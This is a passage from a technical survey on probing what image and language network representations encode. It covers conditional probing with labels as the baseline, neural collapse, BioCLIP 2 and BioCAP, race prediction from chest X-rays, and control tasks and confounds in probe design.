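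If no other class splits this way, the average over 1,000 equally common classes is 0.53 / 1,000, or about 0.0005 bits. This is about 0.005 NMI points, far less than the variation between clusterings. Even if all 26 instrument classes split as sharply as the horns, the average would be 0.014 bits, or about 0.14 points.

By the same arithmetic, a gain of 0.32 points for MoCo-v3 is about 0.03 bits on average. Scenes could be slightly relevant to every class, or about 60 classes could split as sharply by scene as the horns do by person while the other 940 do not split at all. Reporting the gain for each class would distinguish between these possibilities.

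### Conditional probing

Laina and colleagues write that combinations such as a person playing the French horn cannot be discovered without the added concepts, because each photograph has only one label. The extra annotations are necessary, but the reverse probe isn't, because a forward probe can also find the horn player if it takes both the label and the representation as input. Hewitt and colleagues developed this approach for language models and called it *conditional probing*.

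They wanted to know what a network adds to a simple baseline B, such as a vector that identifies a word without its context. Many researchers train one probe on the representation and another on the baseline, then subtract the information that each provides about a property C:

I_𝒱(f(x) → C) − I_𝒱(B → C)

This is *baselined probing*, and it can miss what a representation adds. Suppose the property is the kind of animal (dog or cat) and the location (indoors or outdoors), which has 2 bits of entropy. If the baseline is the breed and the representation records only the location, each provides 1 bit. The difference is zero, even though the representation provides exactly the information that the breed leaves out.

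In conditional probing, both probes receive the baseline. The first gets the baseline followed by zeros in place of the representation, and the second gets the baseline followed by the representation. The difference between their losses estimates

I_𝒱(f(x) → C | B) = H_𝒱(C | B) − H_𝒱(C | B, f(x))

In the animal example, the first probe leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and the second leaves none, so the result is 1 bit, as it should be.

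Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa, a language model with a layer of context-free word vectors followed by twelve layers that take context into account. They used linear probes to sort each word in English text into one of 17 part-of-speech categories, with the word vectors as the baseline.

| RoBERTa layer | Baselined probing | Conditional probing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.219 bits | 0.226 bits |
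| 12 | 0.175 bits | 0.219 bits |

The gain shrinks by a fifth between layers 4 and 12 under the baselined measure, but by only about 3% under the conditional measure. The later layers lose some of the information that the word itself provides, but they keep nearly all of what context adds. For example, layer 12 can still help a probe classify "record" as a noun or a verb in a given sentence.

The methods differ less for ELMo. From the first of its two contextual layers to the second, the baselined result for parts of speech falls from 0.20 to 0.16 bits, and the conditional result falls from 0.22 to 0.20. Conditioning made little difference to the trends for names of people and places or for sentence sentiment.

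In theory, the conditional result is never below the baselined one, because the second probe can always use the representation alone. Some measurements break this rule. For recognising names, a probe on RoBERTa's layer 8 had a held-out loss of 0.168 bits, which rose to 0.171 when the probe also received the word vectors. This is the same kind of estimation error as the negative entries for ImageNet, but the use of top guesses can't be the cause here because the score is a cross-entropy.

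### Labels as the baseline

To apply conditional probing to photographs, we can use the benchmark label as the baseline. The first probe receives 1,000 entries, one for each label, with a 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. The second also receives the 2,048 numbers of the representation. If the concept is "person", the second probe computes

log-odds of a person = b(y) + w · f(x)

The term b(y) accounts for how often people appear in photographs with each label, so the probe gets no credit for the fact that people appear more often with instruments than with birds. The term w · f(x) then has to distinguish between photographs that share a label.

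This forward version doesn't require clusters, so it can detect a concept that the network represents gradually. It gives a separate result for each concept, and the earlier objection was that such results have no natural total. The chain rule provides one if the results are in bits. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) uses it to measure how well a representation records the objects in a scene. A probe predicts each object from the representation and the codes of the earlier objects, and the sum of the losses estimates the total uncertainty. For a concept vector, each probe would likewise receive the label and the entries before it:

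H(C | Y, f(x)) = Σ H(cᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁, Y, f(x))

Subtracting this from the same sum without f(x) would give the total information the representation adds. This calculation would need two probes for each of the 1,343 concepts, and a linear probe might still miss some relationships between the concepts.

Using the same weights w for every label assumes that the network represents people in the same way in all classes, which may be false. Adding a player to an image of a horn might change the representation very differently from moving a fish out of the water and into an angler's hands. A shared probe would then miss some of the information in the representation.

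Training a separate probe inside each class avoids this assumption but leaves each probe very little data. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per class, so after setting aside 20% for testing, a probe has to learn 2,048 weights from about 1,000 photographs. With more weights than examples, a linear probe can usually fit the training photographs perfectly even if the answers are random. The shared probe has about a million photographs and about 3,000 weights.

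A reasonable compromise is to train the shared probe but report its gain for each class. A researcher interested in instruments could also train one probe on all 26 instrument classes, with about 27,000 training photographs, and allow the rate of people to differ by class.

The reverse version inside a class is simpler, because two clusters of horns and one concept need only four counts to estimate the shared information. But a search through many concepts will turn up some coincidences. With 256 held-out horn photographs and 1,343 unrelated concepts, the largest value produced by chance would be around 0.03 bits. The 0.53 bits in the example is far above that, while a gain of 0.02 bits could easily be chance.

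### The difference between two lower bounds

Each cross-entropy estimate of mutual information is a lower bound, but the difference between two such estimates is not a lower bound on the true difference. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and Petersson (2026) warn about this in *InfoTaxa*, a study of insect photographs. Suppose a photograph and a DNA sequence each contain the same 5 bits of information about a species. If one probe finds 4.9 bits in the DNA and another finds 4 in the photograph, the estimated difference is 0.9 bits, even though the DNA adds nothing to the photograph.

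Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used 47,260 insect specimens from BIOSCAN-5M, each with a photograph, a short DNA sequence and taxonomic labels. They represented the photographs with BioCLIP 2, a network trained on pictures of organisms. To find out what the DNA adds, they compared a probe on the photograph's representation with a probe on the representations of both the photograph and the DNA. This is conditional probing with the photograph as the baseline. Adding the DNA reduced the loss in predicting the species by 1.99 bits.

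Subtracting the two separate estimates gave almost the same answer, 11.65 − 9.65 = 2.00 bits. The two methods agree here because the DNA probe already leaves only about 0.15 bits of uncertainty about the species, so the photograph has almost nothing left to add. In general, the difference between the true values is

I(A; Y) − I(B; Y) = I(A; Y | B) − I(B; Y | A)

The difference equals what A adds to B only if B adds nothing to A. This condition isn't guaranteed for ImageNet labels and a network's representation, since each may contain information that the other lacks.

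Conditional probing has a related weakness, because it too subtracts one imperfect loss from another. In the reverse version,

measured gain = I(K; C | Y) + (excess loss of the first probe) − (excess loss of the second)

A probe's excess is the amount by which its loss exceeds the true conditional entropy. Excess in the first probe makes the gain too high, and excess in the second makes it too low. For this reason, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe their 1.99 bits as a gain in prediction, not an exact measurement of conditional information. When they used linear probes, adding the photograph to the DNA raised the loss from 0.78 to 0.95 bits, a much larger error than the one for RoBERTa.

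Using labels as the baseline makes the first kind of error easier to avoid. The first probe only has to estimate how often each cluster occurs with each label, and a linear probe with a separate input for every label can represent any set of these frequencies. With enough photographs, its excess loss is small. Most of the error then comes from the second probe, so the measured gain is more likely to be too low than too high. This argument applies to gains in cross-entropy but not to the NMI changes that Laina and colleagues report.

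### What clustering discards

The insect study also gives an idea of how much information can disappear when an algorithm replaces a representation with clusters. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared the information that their clusters share with each taxonomic rank with the amount that a probe finds in the full representation:

| Taxonomic rank | Clusters | Probe on the representation | Ratio |
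|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 2.16 bits | 2.39 bits | 0.90 |
| Family | 4.65 bits | 5.72 bits | 0.81 |
| Genus | 5.09 bits | 8.33 bits | 0.61 |
| Species | 5.17 bits | 9.65 bits | 0.54 |

The clusters capture most of the information about broad groups but little of what distinguishes species within a genus. From genus to species, the probe gains 1.32 bits and the clusters gain only 0.08.

Some of this loss was unavoidable. The algorithm required at least 100 specimens per cluster, so it could form at most 472 clusters, plus one group for specimens that fit none of them. Assigning a specimen to one of these 473 groups can convey at most 8.9 bits. The ratios are also approximate, because the probe may miss information in the representation and chance agreement can inflate the clusters' score. Both errors make the ratio too high, so the real loss may be greater.

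K-means with 1,000 clusters is a different algorithm on different photographs, so these percentages don't carry over to ImageNet. But a limit applies to both:

I(K; C | Y) ≤ H(K | Y)

Once the labels are known, the concepts can add at most H(K | Y) of information about the clusters, which is the uncertainty the labels leave. If a network has exactly one cluster for each label, H(K | Y) is zero and the concepts add no information about the clusters, however the network arranges the photographs within each one.

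This limit may explain part of the contrast between MoCo-v1 and MoCo-v3. Labels alone give an NMI score of 47.70 for MoCo-v1 and 67.69 for MoCo-v3, which leaves roughly 52 and 32 points for other concepts to explain. Objects account for about 5% of the remaining points in both networks, so the object gain may be smaller for MoCo-v3 only because fewer points remain. Scenes account for 5.6% of the remaining points in MoCo-v1 but 1% in MoCo-v3, and the limit doesn't explain that difference.

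Because K is computed from f(x), the data processing inequality also gives

I(K; C | Y) ≤ I(f(x); C | Y)

If concepts reliably add information about the clusters, the representation must hold at least that much information beyond the labels. It may still hold such information even if the concepts add none.

A researcher could look for finer distinctions by clustering the photographs of each label separately. If only the French horns are clustered, the larger differences between horns and other objects can't determine the groups. The algorithm would produce groups even if the horns differed mainly in brightness, so the probe would still have to test whether "person" predicts them. The forward probe with labels as its baseline doesn't require choosing clusters. It is the safer test for networks trained on the labels, because their clusters match the labels most closely and leave the least for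 a reverse probe to find.

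## Do models trained on the labels keep what the labels leave out?

Training on ImageNet's labels doesn't reward a network for distinguishing a photograph of a French horn and its player from one of a French horn alone. Both photographs have the same label, so a difference between their representations is at best useless to the classifier. This suggests that training removes what the labels don't name. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) also found that texture classifiers with less variation within each class tended to be more accurate on test pictures.

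There is also reason to expect these models to keep what the labels leave out. ImageNet has classes for bridegrooms and scuba divers, so features that respond to people help a model recognise those classes. The same features may respond to a horn player, even though they don't help it recognise the horn. A later layer would have to cancel that response to remove information about the player. The results for supervised networks in the 2022 ranking don't show whether they keep such information, because the concept vector included the labels.

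### Objects in scene networks, positions in object networks

Early studies supported the second expectation. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou et al., 2014) examined a network trained to sort about 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene. Paid workers looked at the image regions that activated each unit most strongly and described what the regions had in common. Many units in the later layers responded to particular objects, such as beds or lamps, although no training label named an object. In 2017, *Network Dissection* replaced the workers' judgement with an automatic comparison against labelled image regions and also found object detectors in scene networks.

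A bed detector is closely tied to the label "bedroom", so these results don't show that a network separates pictures with the same label. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem in 2016 by placing objects at random positions and sizes on unrelated backgrounds. Their 5,760 images showed 64 objects from eight categories, and a probe couldn't infer an object's position from its category. Even so, position, size and pose were easier to read from the later layers of a network trained to recognise objects than from its earlier layers.

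### Neural collapse

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho reported that the first expectation can hold almost exactly if training continues for long enough, a result they called *neural collapse*. In the last layer before the classification step, the vectors of each class converge on their average, the class mean, and the class means spread out until they are all equally far apart. The means of the four breeds in the earlier example would form the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

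The usual measure of the shrinking is

NC1 = tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / M

Here Σ_W is the covariance of the vectors around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around their common centre, and M is the number of classes. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The pseudo-inverse, ⁺, works like division by Σ_B but leaves out any direction in which the class means don't differ. A value near zero means that, in the directions that separate the classes, vectors differ far less within classes than between them.

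That restriction matters for probing because M class means can differ in at most M − 1 directions, so with ten classes NC1 covers at most nine. Suppose the means of the four breeds differ only in the first three numbers of a representation, and a fourth number records whether the animal is indoors. If the first three numbers are the same for every photograph of a breed, NC1 is zero, but a linear probe can still read perfectly whether the animal is indoors.

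### What would a probe find after collapse?

If all the vectors in a class became identical, the representation would depend only on the label. The conditional information I(f(x); C | Y) would then be zero, and no probe could detect the horn player.

Real collapse is never that complete, and a probe can still pick up small differences. Suppose the class means are 10 units apart, and horns with and without a player differ by only 0.01 units in some direction. If the other variation in that direction is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.002, a threshold halfway between the two groups is 2.5 standard deviations from each group's mean. A linear probe would then be right 99.4% of the time. But it would need very large weights, so training that penalises large weights could miss the difference.

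A reverse probe would miss it too, because K-means would put all the horns in one cluster. Collapse can therefore make reverse probes fail well before it removes the information that a forward probe can use.

Probes at earlier layers should find more of what the labels leave out. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) found collapse in a network's top layer and less collapse in the layer below it. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) suggested that collapse might spread backwards from the last layer, with each layer collapsing once the one after it has settled. If so, the safest layer to probe would depend on how long the network had trained.

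### How complete is the collapse in practice?

Small networks trained on easy datasets come close to the ideal. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units each. In the last hidden layer, NC1 fell from 1.25 to 0.004 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and from 48.1 to 0.0013 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). NC1 was lower in deeper layers and fell in every layer with further training.

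Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto also measured how the units' activations correlate within each class. They split the pictures of a class into two random halves and compared the correlations in each half. The difference between the halves grew to between 14 and 242 times its starting value, so by this measure the classes became more variable. Both results can hold because correlations ignore the size of a variation. But a growing difference between random halves could be noise, and it isn't evidence that the networks kept any particular concept. Units that had stopped responding to whole classes also affected the correlations, although the increase remained after a correction for them.

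A small vision transformer in *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) did not quite reach this. Its NC1 on MNIST levelled off between 0.015 and 0.021 and never fell below the study's strict threshold of 0.01 in 800 passes over the data.

Vectors from the same class vary much more on ImageNet than on MNIST. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measure this variation by dividing the typical distance of a vector from its class mean by the length of that mean. This ratio counts variation in every direction, including those that NC1 ignores. It was 0.00075 for a ResNet-18 on MNIST and 0.33 on ImageNet. They credit the ImageNet figure to a 2024 study by Cui and colleagues. The classes that networks recognise least accurately vary the most.

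Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. ImageNet is a harder task, and even the original study of neural collapse found much more variation within classes on a subset of ImageNet than on MNIST. Modern training also works against collapse, because researchers usually stop training early and randomly alter the training images, which adds variation within each class.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for ordinary training runs. It tracked NC1 in a ResNet-50 on two photo datasets and in the language model BERT on two text datasets, and found no strong evidence of collapse on any of the four. NC1 on the training data was within a factor of ten of NC1 on held-out data. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) treats the fall in training loss and collapse as separate processes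 that can run at different speeds, so the training loss isn't a reliable guide to when collapse happens.

The variation that remains in ImageNet classifiers could encode many unlabelled concepts, but these results don't identify what it contains. Tests on new tasks give some indirect evidence. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse*, versions of a network that collapsed more on their training data did worse on other tasks, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) cites several earlier studies in which networks with more varied last-layer features transferred better.

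*On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* seems to contradict this. In its experiments, the more collapsed top layer was better than the layer below at recognising new classes from five examples each. The explanation may be that compact groups help with recognising new classes, whereas a task that divides an old class, as in the horn player example, needs the differences within that class.

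### BioCLIP 2: training on the names of species

The most detailed recent evidence comes from biology. In *BIOCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer on 214 million pictures of organisms with about 952,000 different taxonomic labels. The same network, BioCLIP 2, produced the insect representations in the DNA study described earlier.

Its labels are text. For each picture the text gives the organism's place in the biological hierarchy, from kingdom down to species, or its scientific or common name. One network converts the picture into a vector z of 768 numbers, and another converts each label k into a vector μ(k) of the same length. Training minimises

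loss = −log [exp(z · μ(s) / τ) / Σ exp(z · μ(k) / τ)]

where s is the correct label, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the labels being compared. The picture's vector should therefore match its own label better than the others. Related species share most of their text, so they tend to end up near one another.

BioCLIP 2 did not learn from taxonomic labels alone. It started from CLIP, which had already trained on two billion web pictures with captions, and it saw another 26 million of those pictures during training. Gu and colleagues then froze the network and trained simple classifiers on its vectors for five tasks. They did the same for several other networks:

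| Task | CLIP | Supervised ImageNet-21K | DINOv2 | BioCLIP | BioCLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FishNet: habitat and ecological role | 27.9 | 29.4 | 37.4 | 30.1 | 39.8 |
| NeWT: 164 yes/no tasks | 83.4 | 75.8 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 89.1 |
| AwA2: animal attributes | 61.6 | 52.7 | 48.6 | 65.9 | 69.5 |
| Herbarium 19: new plant species | 18.2 | 14.9 | 28.1 | 26.8 | 48.6 |
| PlantDoc: plant disease | 22.3 | 25.1 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
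| Average | 42.7 | 39.6 | 47.3 | 49.0 | 57.5 |

BioCLIP, the predecessor of BioCLIP 2, is a smaller network trained on ten million pictures. The scores are all percentages, but some are not accuracies, so their average is only a rough guide. On PlantDoc, the top three networks are too close to rank because scores vary by two to four points between runs.

The network trained on ordinary ImageNet-21K labels has the lowest average. This may be partly because it divides pictures into coarser patches than the others do, but its result is still a reason not to credit label training in general. The choice of labels and pictures probably matters a great deal.

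The extra web pictures don't explain most of the gain. Gu and colleagues left them out of a smaller experiment with ten million biological pictures, and reported that the average over the same five tasks still rose from CLIP's 42.7 to 48.5, though the score for animal attributes fell from 61.6 to 58.0. Every version started from CLIP, so none of these experiments shows what a network trained from scratch would learn from species names.

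### Which tests control for species?

If the species determines the answer to a task, a network that records only the species can succeed.

| Test | Could knowing the species be enough? |
|---|---|
| FishNet | Yes, because habitat and role belong to the species |
| AwA2 | Partly: attributes belong to the species, but the five test species are new to the classifier |
| Herbarium 19 | Yes, because the answer is the species |
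| PlantDoc | Partly: the plant narrows down the possible diseases |
| NeWT | It depends on the task |
| Life stage and sex | No, because both occur within each species |

In FishNet, all fish of a species have the same attribute values, as birds do after the majority vote, so H(C | Y) is zero. A good score is still useful to a biologist because it means a simple classifier can predict habitat from the representation. Gu and colleagues show that freshwater fish separate more clearly from the rest as the training set grows.

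AwA2 is harder to pass by recognising a species and recalling its attributes, because the classifier is trained on 45 kinds of animal and tested on five others. But if the network represents an unfamiliar animal much like its relatives, the classifier can predict their attributes for it. In Herbarium 19, a species is "new" if the clustering step has no labelled examples of it. Gu and colleagues removed copies of the test pictures from BioCLIP 2's training set, but the set may still contain other pictures of the same species.

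PlantDoc combines 13 plants with various diseases, and *BIOCAP* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) counts 27 classes in it. If every class were equally common, a classifier that always recognised the plant but guessed the disease at random would be right 1/n of the time on a plant with n classes. Each plant would then contribute the equivalent of one correct class, for an overall accuracy of 13/27, or 48%. BioCLIP 2 scores 40.4%, so this result alone isn't evidence that its representation records disease. The comparison is a little harsh, since the classifier using BioCLIP 2 had only one example per class to learn from.

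The tests for life stage and sex do control for species. For life stage, Gu and colleagues used NeWT pictures of juveniles and adults and tested whether a classifier could tell them apart within each species. For sex, they chose 81 bird species whose males and females look different, and tested on 20 males and 20 females of each. A classifier that used only the species would be right half the time.

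The researchers trained versions of the network on 1, 10, 50 and 214 million pictures. With more data, classifiers became better at telling juveniles from adults and males from females. Species classifiers also became less affected by these differences. One trained only on juveniles recognised more of the adults, and one trained only on females recognised more of the males. This is the best evidence in the study that a network trained on species names can still separate individuals of the same species.

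### Where does the variation within a species go?

Gu and colleagues explain the two improvements by geometry. Write a picture's vector as z = μ(s) + δ, where δ is its difference from the vector of its own label. The loss depends on the picture only through the products

z · μ(k) = μ(s) · μ(k) + δ · μ(k)

If δ is perpendicular to every label vector, all the terms δ · μ(k) are zero and the loss is the same as for δ = 0, so removing the difference during training would not lower the loss.

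For example, suppose the label vector is (1, 0, 0) for "beagle" and (0, 1, 0) for "poodle". An image of a beagle indoors has the vector (1, 0, 0.1), and an image of a beagle outdoors has (1, 0, −0.1). Both score 1 for "beagle" and 0 for "poodle", and a probe can read the location from the third number. CLIP-style models usually rescale each vector to length 1, which here lowers the "beagle" score by only half a percent.

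In practice, 952,000 label vectors in a 768-dimensional space almost certainly leave no direction perpendicular to all of them. But only labels that compete with the correct one have much effect on the loss. The study's formal result is an approximation for small δ and well-separated species, conditions under which the loss hardly penalises small differences in any direction.

To test the explanation, Gu and colleagues calculated what share of the variation between juveniles and adults, or between males and females, lies in the directions spanned by the species. The share fell as the training set grew. This decline is more informative than a low share alone, which would be weak evidence because even a random direction has an expected share of only 11% if 81 species span 81 of the 768 dimensions.

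They also measured how well two groups A and B within a species separate:

FDR = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / (σ_A² + σ_B²)

The ratio divides the squared distance between the group means by the variation within the groups. It rose with more data even though the means of juveniles and adults moved closer together, because the variation within each group shrank by a larger factor than the squared distance. For instance, if the squared distance halves and the variation falls to a quarter, the ratio doubles.

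Gu and colleagues conclude that BioCLIP 2 doesn't undergo neural collapse. Their measurements fit a partial collapse better, in which unlabelled differences get smaller but easier to read. They argue that full collapse shouldn't occur because the hierarchy makes some label vectors more similar than others and because there are far more labels than dimensions. These reasons explain why the class means can't all be equally far apart, but not why vectors within a species should stay different.

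The perpendicular directions explain why training can leave the variation intact, but not why the groups separate better with more data. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of this second effect. One possible explanation is that recognising both the male and the female of a species requires features for each, and that training on many species improves these features.

### What do captions add?

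If names alone preserved everything, adding descriptions to the training data would make little difference. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training BioCAP, which has the same design as the first BioCLIP, on the same ten million pictures, but with a caption as well as a name for each. A language model that can process images wrote the captions, using example captions and, where available, Wikipedia descriptions.

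BioCAP identified species better, with an average accuracy of 46.4% over ten tests without further training, against 37.6% for BioCLIP. The captions therefore helped even with the task that the names define. The more revealing comparison uses INQUIRE-Rerank, where a model receives a written query and has to move the matching photographs to the top of a list of 100. The scores measure how precise the top 50 places are:

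| Query type | CLIP | BioCLIP | BioCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 30.8 | 27.4 | 37.1 |
| Behaviour | 32.9 | 27.2 | 33.6 |
| Context | 37.2 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| Species | 37.1 | 41.1 | 43.0 |

BioCLIP is better than CLIP on species queries and worse on every other type of query. BioCAP is about level with CLIP on behaviour and context queries, where its captions seem to make up for what training on names lost.

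The loss may be on the text side, though. After training only on names, a model may no longer interpret a sentence about behaviour correctly, even if its picture vectors still record the behaviour. A linear probe on the picture vectors would test whether they do. In Zhang and colleagues' plot of the vectors for three bird species, BioCLIP separates the species but mixes flying, perching and standing birds, while BioCAP separates these too. The plot compresses hundreds of dimensions into two, so it can hide a difference that a probe would find.

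Caption quality mattered. In a smaller experiment, captions generated by simply asking for a brief description of the image lowered species accuracy from 30.2% to 27.0%, while the full method raised it to 33.8%. The captions' content probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues' theory treats pose as noise that good captions help a network discard, but some of their captions mention that a bird is perched on a branch, which may lead the network to record pose.

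### Patient race in chest X-rays

Users sometimes want to know whether a network has kept information they would prefer it to discard. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. Predicting race from body-mass index gave an AUC of only 0.55, and predicting it from the distribution of diseases gave 0.61. The networks were trained on race labels, so the result concerns what the images contain. A network trained to detect disease might still discard the information about race.

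In 2023, Glocker and colleagues froze a network trained on disease labels and trained a new final layer to predict race. Disease rates and patient characteristics such as age differ between racial groups in such datasets, so a probe can use information about disease or age to predict race better. When they resampled the test set to correct for these differences, part of the network's performance gap between groups disappeared. They concluded that such a probe is not enough to establish whether the network's disease predictions use race.

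## What else could explain a probe's result?

A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, the probe that Glocker and colleagues trained to predict race partly used differences in age and disease between the groups. A probe can also fail even when the network represents the concept.

### Memorising the answers

A probe that sorts words into parts of speech can score well even if the representation contains no grammar. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to output "verb" whenever it receives the vector for "walk". The probe would usually be right, though not for "a long walk".

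Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). It uses a *control task* like the one in the experiment by Voita and Titov, where each distinct word has a random tag, so "walk" might always count as an adjective. *Selectivity* compares the two tasks:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Voita and Titov report accuracies that give a selectivity of 93.7 − 96.3 = −2.6 points for layer 0 of ELMo and 97.5 − 91.9 = 5.6 points for layer 1.

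Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo were not selective. Linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks but more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not make the neural networks more selective, but other ways of restricting them did. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at identifying parts of speech, but probes on the second layer were substantially more selective.

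Selectivity is hard to interpret because the control accuracy depends on more than the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* points out that a probe can pass the control task by memorising the tags of familiar words and guessing the most common tag for new ones. Its accuracy is then

1 − (share of new words) × (error rate of the guess)

If 5% of the test words are new and the most common tag is right for 20% of those new words, the accuracy is 1 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 96%.

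Selectivity also depends on the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) compared three probing methods on a trained language model and on one with random weights. Accuracy on the control task dropped substantially for all three methods when the weights were random. Random tags are easier to memorise when a representation distinguishes words clearly, so this clarity may partly explain low selectivity. It could also partly explain why ELMo's second layer was more selective than its first.

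For photographs, the closest counterpart to a word is a class, since no photograph appears in both the training and the test set. We could give each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes a random yes/no answer. If the 1,000 class means are linearly independent, some linear rule on 2,048 numbers gives the right answer for every class mean. A network trained on the labels would probably do well on this control task, because its representation separates the classes.

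Conditional probing avoids the problem because both probes receive the label. The one without the representation can already use the label to look up every random answer, so the representation adds nothing. Shuffling the concept among photographs with the same label, as suggested earlier for reverse probes, shows how much of a measured gain is estimation error.

### Untrained networks

Another common comparison uses a network with the same design but random weights. Since this network has not learned from data, a probe's success on it comes from the input, the design and the probe itself. For example, random weights may preserve an image's overall brightness and colour, which could be enough for a probe to detect many pictures of snow.

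Hewitt and Liang found that part-of-speech probes were about as accurate on a baseline with random representations as on ELMo's second layer, but much less selective. This suggests that the probe on the random baseline relied more on memorising words. Comparing accuracy alone would have made training seem to add almost nothing.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows whether training made the concept easier to read. If a probe does equally well on both, that doesn't show that the trained network lacks the concept, since both may represent it, just as both may preserve the colour of the sky.

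### Concepts that occur together

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining networks, overstates what high selectivity shows by treating it as a sign that a representation encodes the property under test. A probe for "person" can have high selectivity even if it is actually detecting stage lights, because it still does well on the real task and badly on random answers.

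The comparison within a label can fail in the same way. Suppose a network clusters French horn photographs by whether the background is plain, regardless of whether a person is present. Sellers often photograph a horn on its own against a plain background, so people might appear in 10% of the plain-background cluster and 90% of the other. If the clusters are the same size, they share about 0.53 bits of information with "person", the same as in the earlier example of a network that separates horns by the presence of people.

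Adding the background B to the baseline distinguishes the two cases:

I(K; person | Y, B)

This is zero for the network that uses only the background, since B already determines the cluster. For a network that responds to people, it stays above zero as long as some photographs break the usual pattern, such as a player in front of a plain wall. If no such photographs exist, no probe can distinguish the two networks.

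de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, give evidence that this kind of confusion happens in practice. They studied Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that converts a picture into vectors and passes them to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. They trained linear probes on these vectors to recognise properties of objects, with 16 pictures for each of four colours, four materials and so on.

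They also built a probe without using labels for its answers. Their method asks the model a question such as which word best describes an object's colour, then calculates how small changes in the picture's vectors would change the answer. Averaging this over several pictures gives a linear approximation of how the model itself answers the question. The table shows how often each method chose correctly among four options, where guessing would be right 25% of the time:

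| Property | Trained linear probe (%) | Decoder-as-a-Probe (%) | The model's own answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.0 | 72.5 | 90.0 |
| Material | 63.6 | 78.9 | 89.5 |
| Shape | 51.9 | 65.5 | 74.2 |
| Activity | 80.3 | 84.9 | 90.2 |
| Object name | 86.8 | 78.7 | 82.3 |

The trained probe is best at naming objects and much worse at naming colours. De Senneville and colleagues think this is because it relies on the most prominent information in the vectors, which is the object's identity. If most of the yellow examples are taxis, the probe may learn to detect taxis rather than yellow.

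The high score for object names supports this explanation, because it shows that 16 examples per answer are enough for a prominent property. Another experiment also supports it. When the team changed the model's vectors along the directions that the trained probes had found for yes/no attributes, the model gave the object a different name 16.8% of the time, compared with 4.7% for the team's own method. For colours, materials, shapes and activities, where the trained probes had 256 pictures per answer, the rates were closer, at 10.9% and 8.7%. More data may have helped the probes separate an attribute from the objects that usually have it.

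A more direct test would train the colour probe on the same objects in every colour. If object identity is the cause, the probe's accuracy should rise. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* also can't replace probing in general, because it needs a language model that answers questions about the representation, and the networks that Laina and colleagues ranked don't have one.

### Examples that do not give the answer away

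Researchers can also prevent some of this confusion when they build the dataset. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, did so for four abstract concepts in text: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. Their procedure produces pairs of passages with the same structure, only one of which contains the concept:

1. Take one to three consecutive sentences from a published book as a template. The templates have no connection with the concept.
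2. Give a language model a definition of the concept and ask it to imitate the template's structure twice, once with the concept present and once with it absent.
3. Change the setting, such as sport, politics or music, every five examples.
4. Have a language model relabel every passage according to the definition. The team refined its instructions until it agreed with human labels on more than 90% of at least 360 passages.
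5. Keep a pair only if its two passages received opposite labels.

In one template, a Miss Anstice says what she wants some girls to understand. In the version with ambition, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers, while in the version without it, Sarah posts that she needs her followers to see something. A probe can't separate these passages by length, setting or the presence of a quotation, but it might still respond to single words such as "aim".

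The probes' accuracy was well above 50% in all later layers of the language model Llama-3-8B, but close to 50% on the input vector of the final word. So the final word alone did not reveal the answer. This check doesn't rule out clues earlier in the passage.

The team also trained probes on random labels, or on vectors from random text, and tested them on the original data. These controls are weaker than Hewitt and Liang's control task. A probe trained on labels unrelated to the examples should be right about half the time on a balanced test set, whatever the representation contains. The drop in accuracy would therefore occur even if the original probe had relied on the word "aim".

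Their third control limits the probe's size. They compressed the vectors, which have 4,096 numbers in Llama-3-8B, and report that probes with fewer than 80 parameters still had good accuracy. This makes memorisation unlikely, but compression may preserve a clue that occurs with the concept just as well as it preserves the concept itself.

### How much data does a probe need, and how clean?

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues measured how the amount and quality of training data affect probes. They tested five kinds of probe on eight image classifiers trained on six datasets, and averaged each result over five repetitions.

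For concepts relevant to the classifier's task, probes trained on 250 examples reached on average 97.3% of their best accuracy. Probes for irrelevant concepts needed more examples and still gave significantly worse results. The researchers suggest that a classifier is less likely to retain information it doesn't use.

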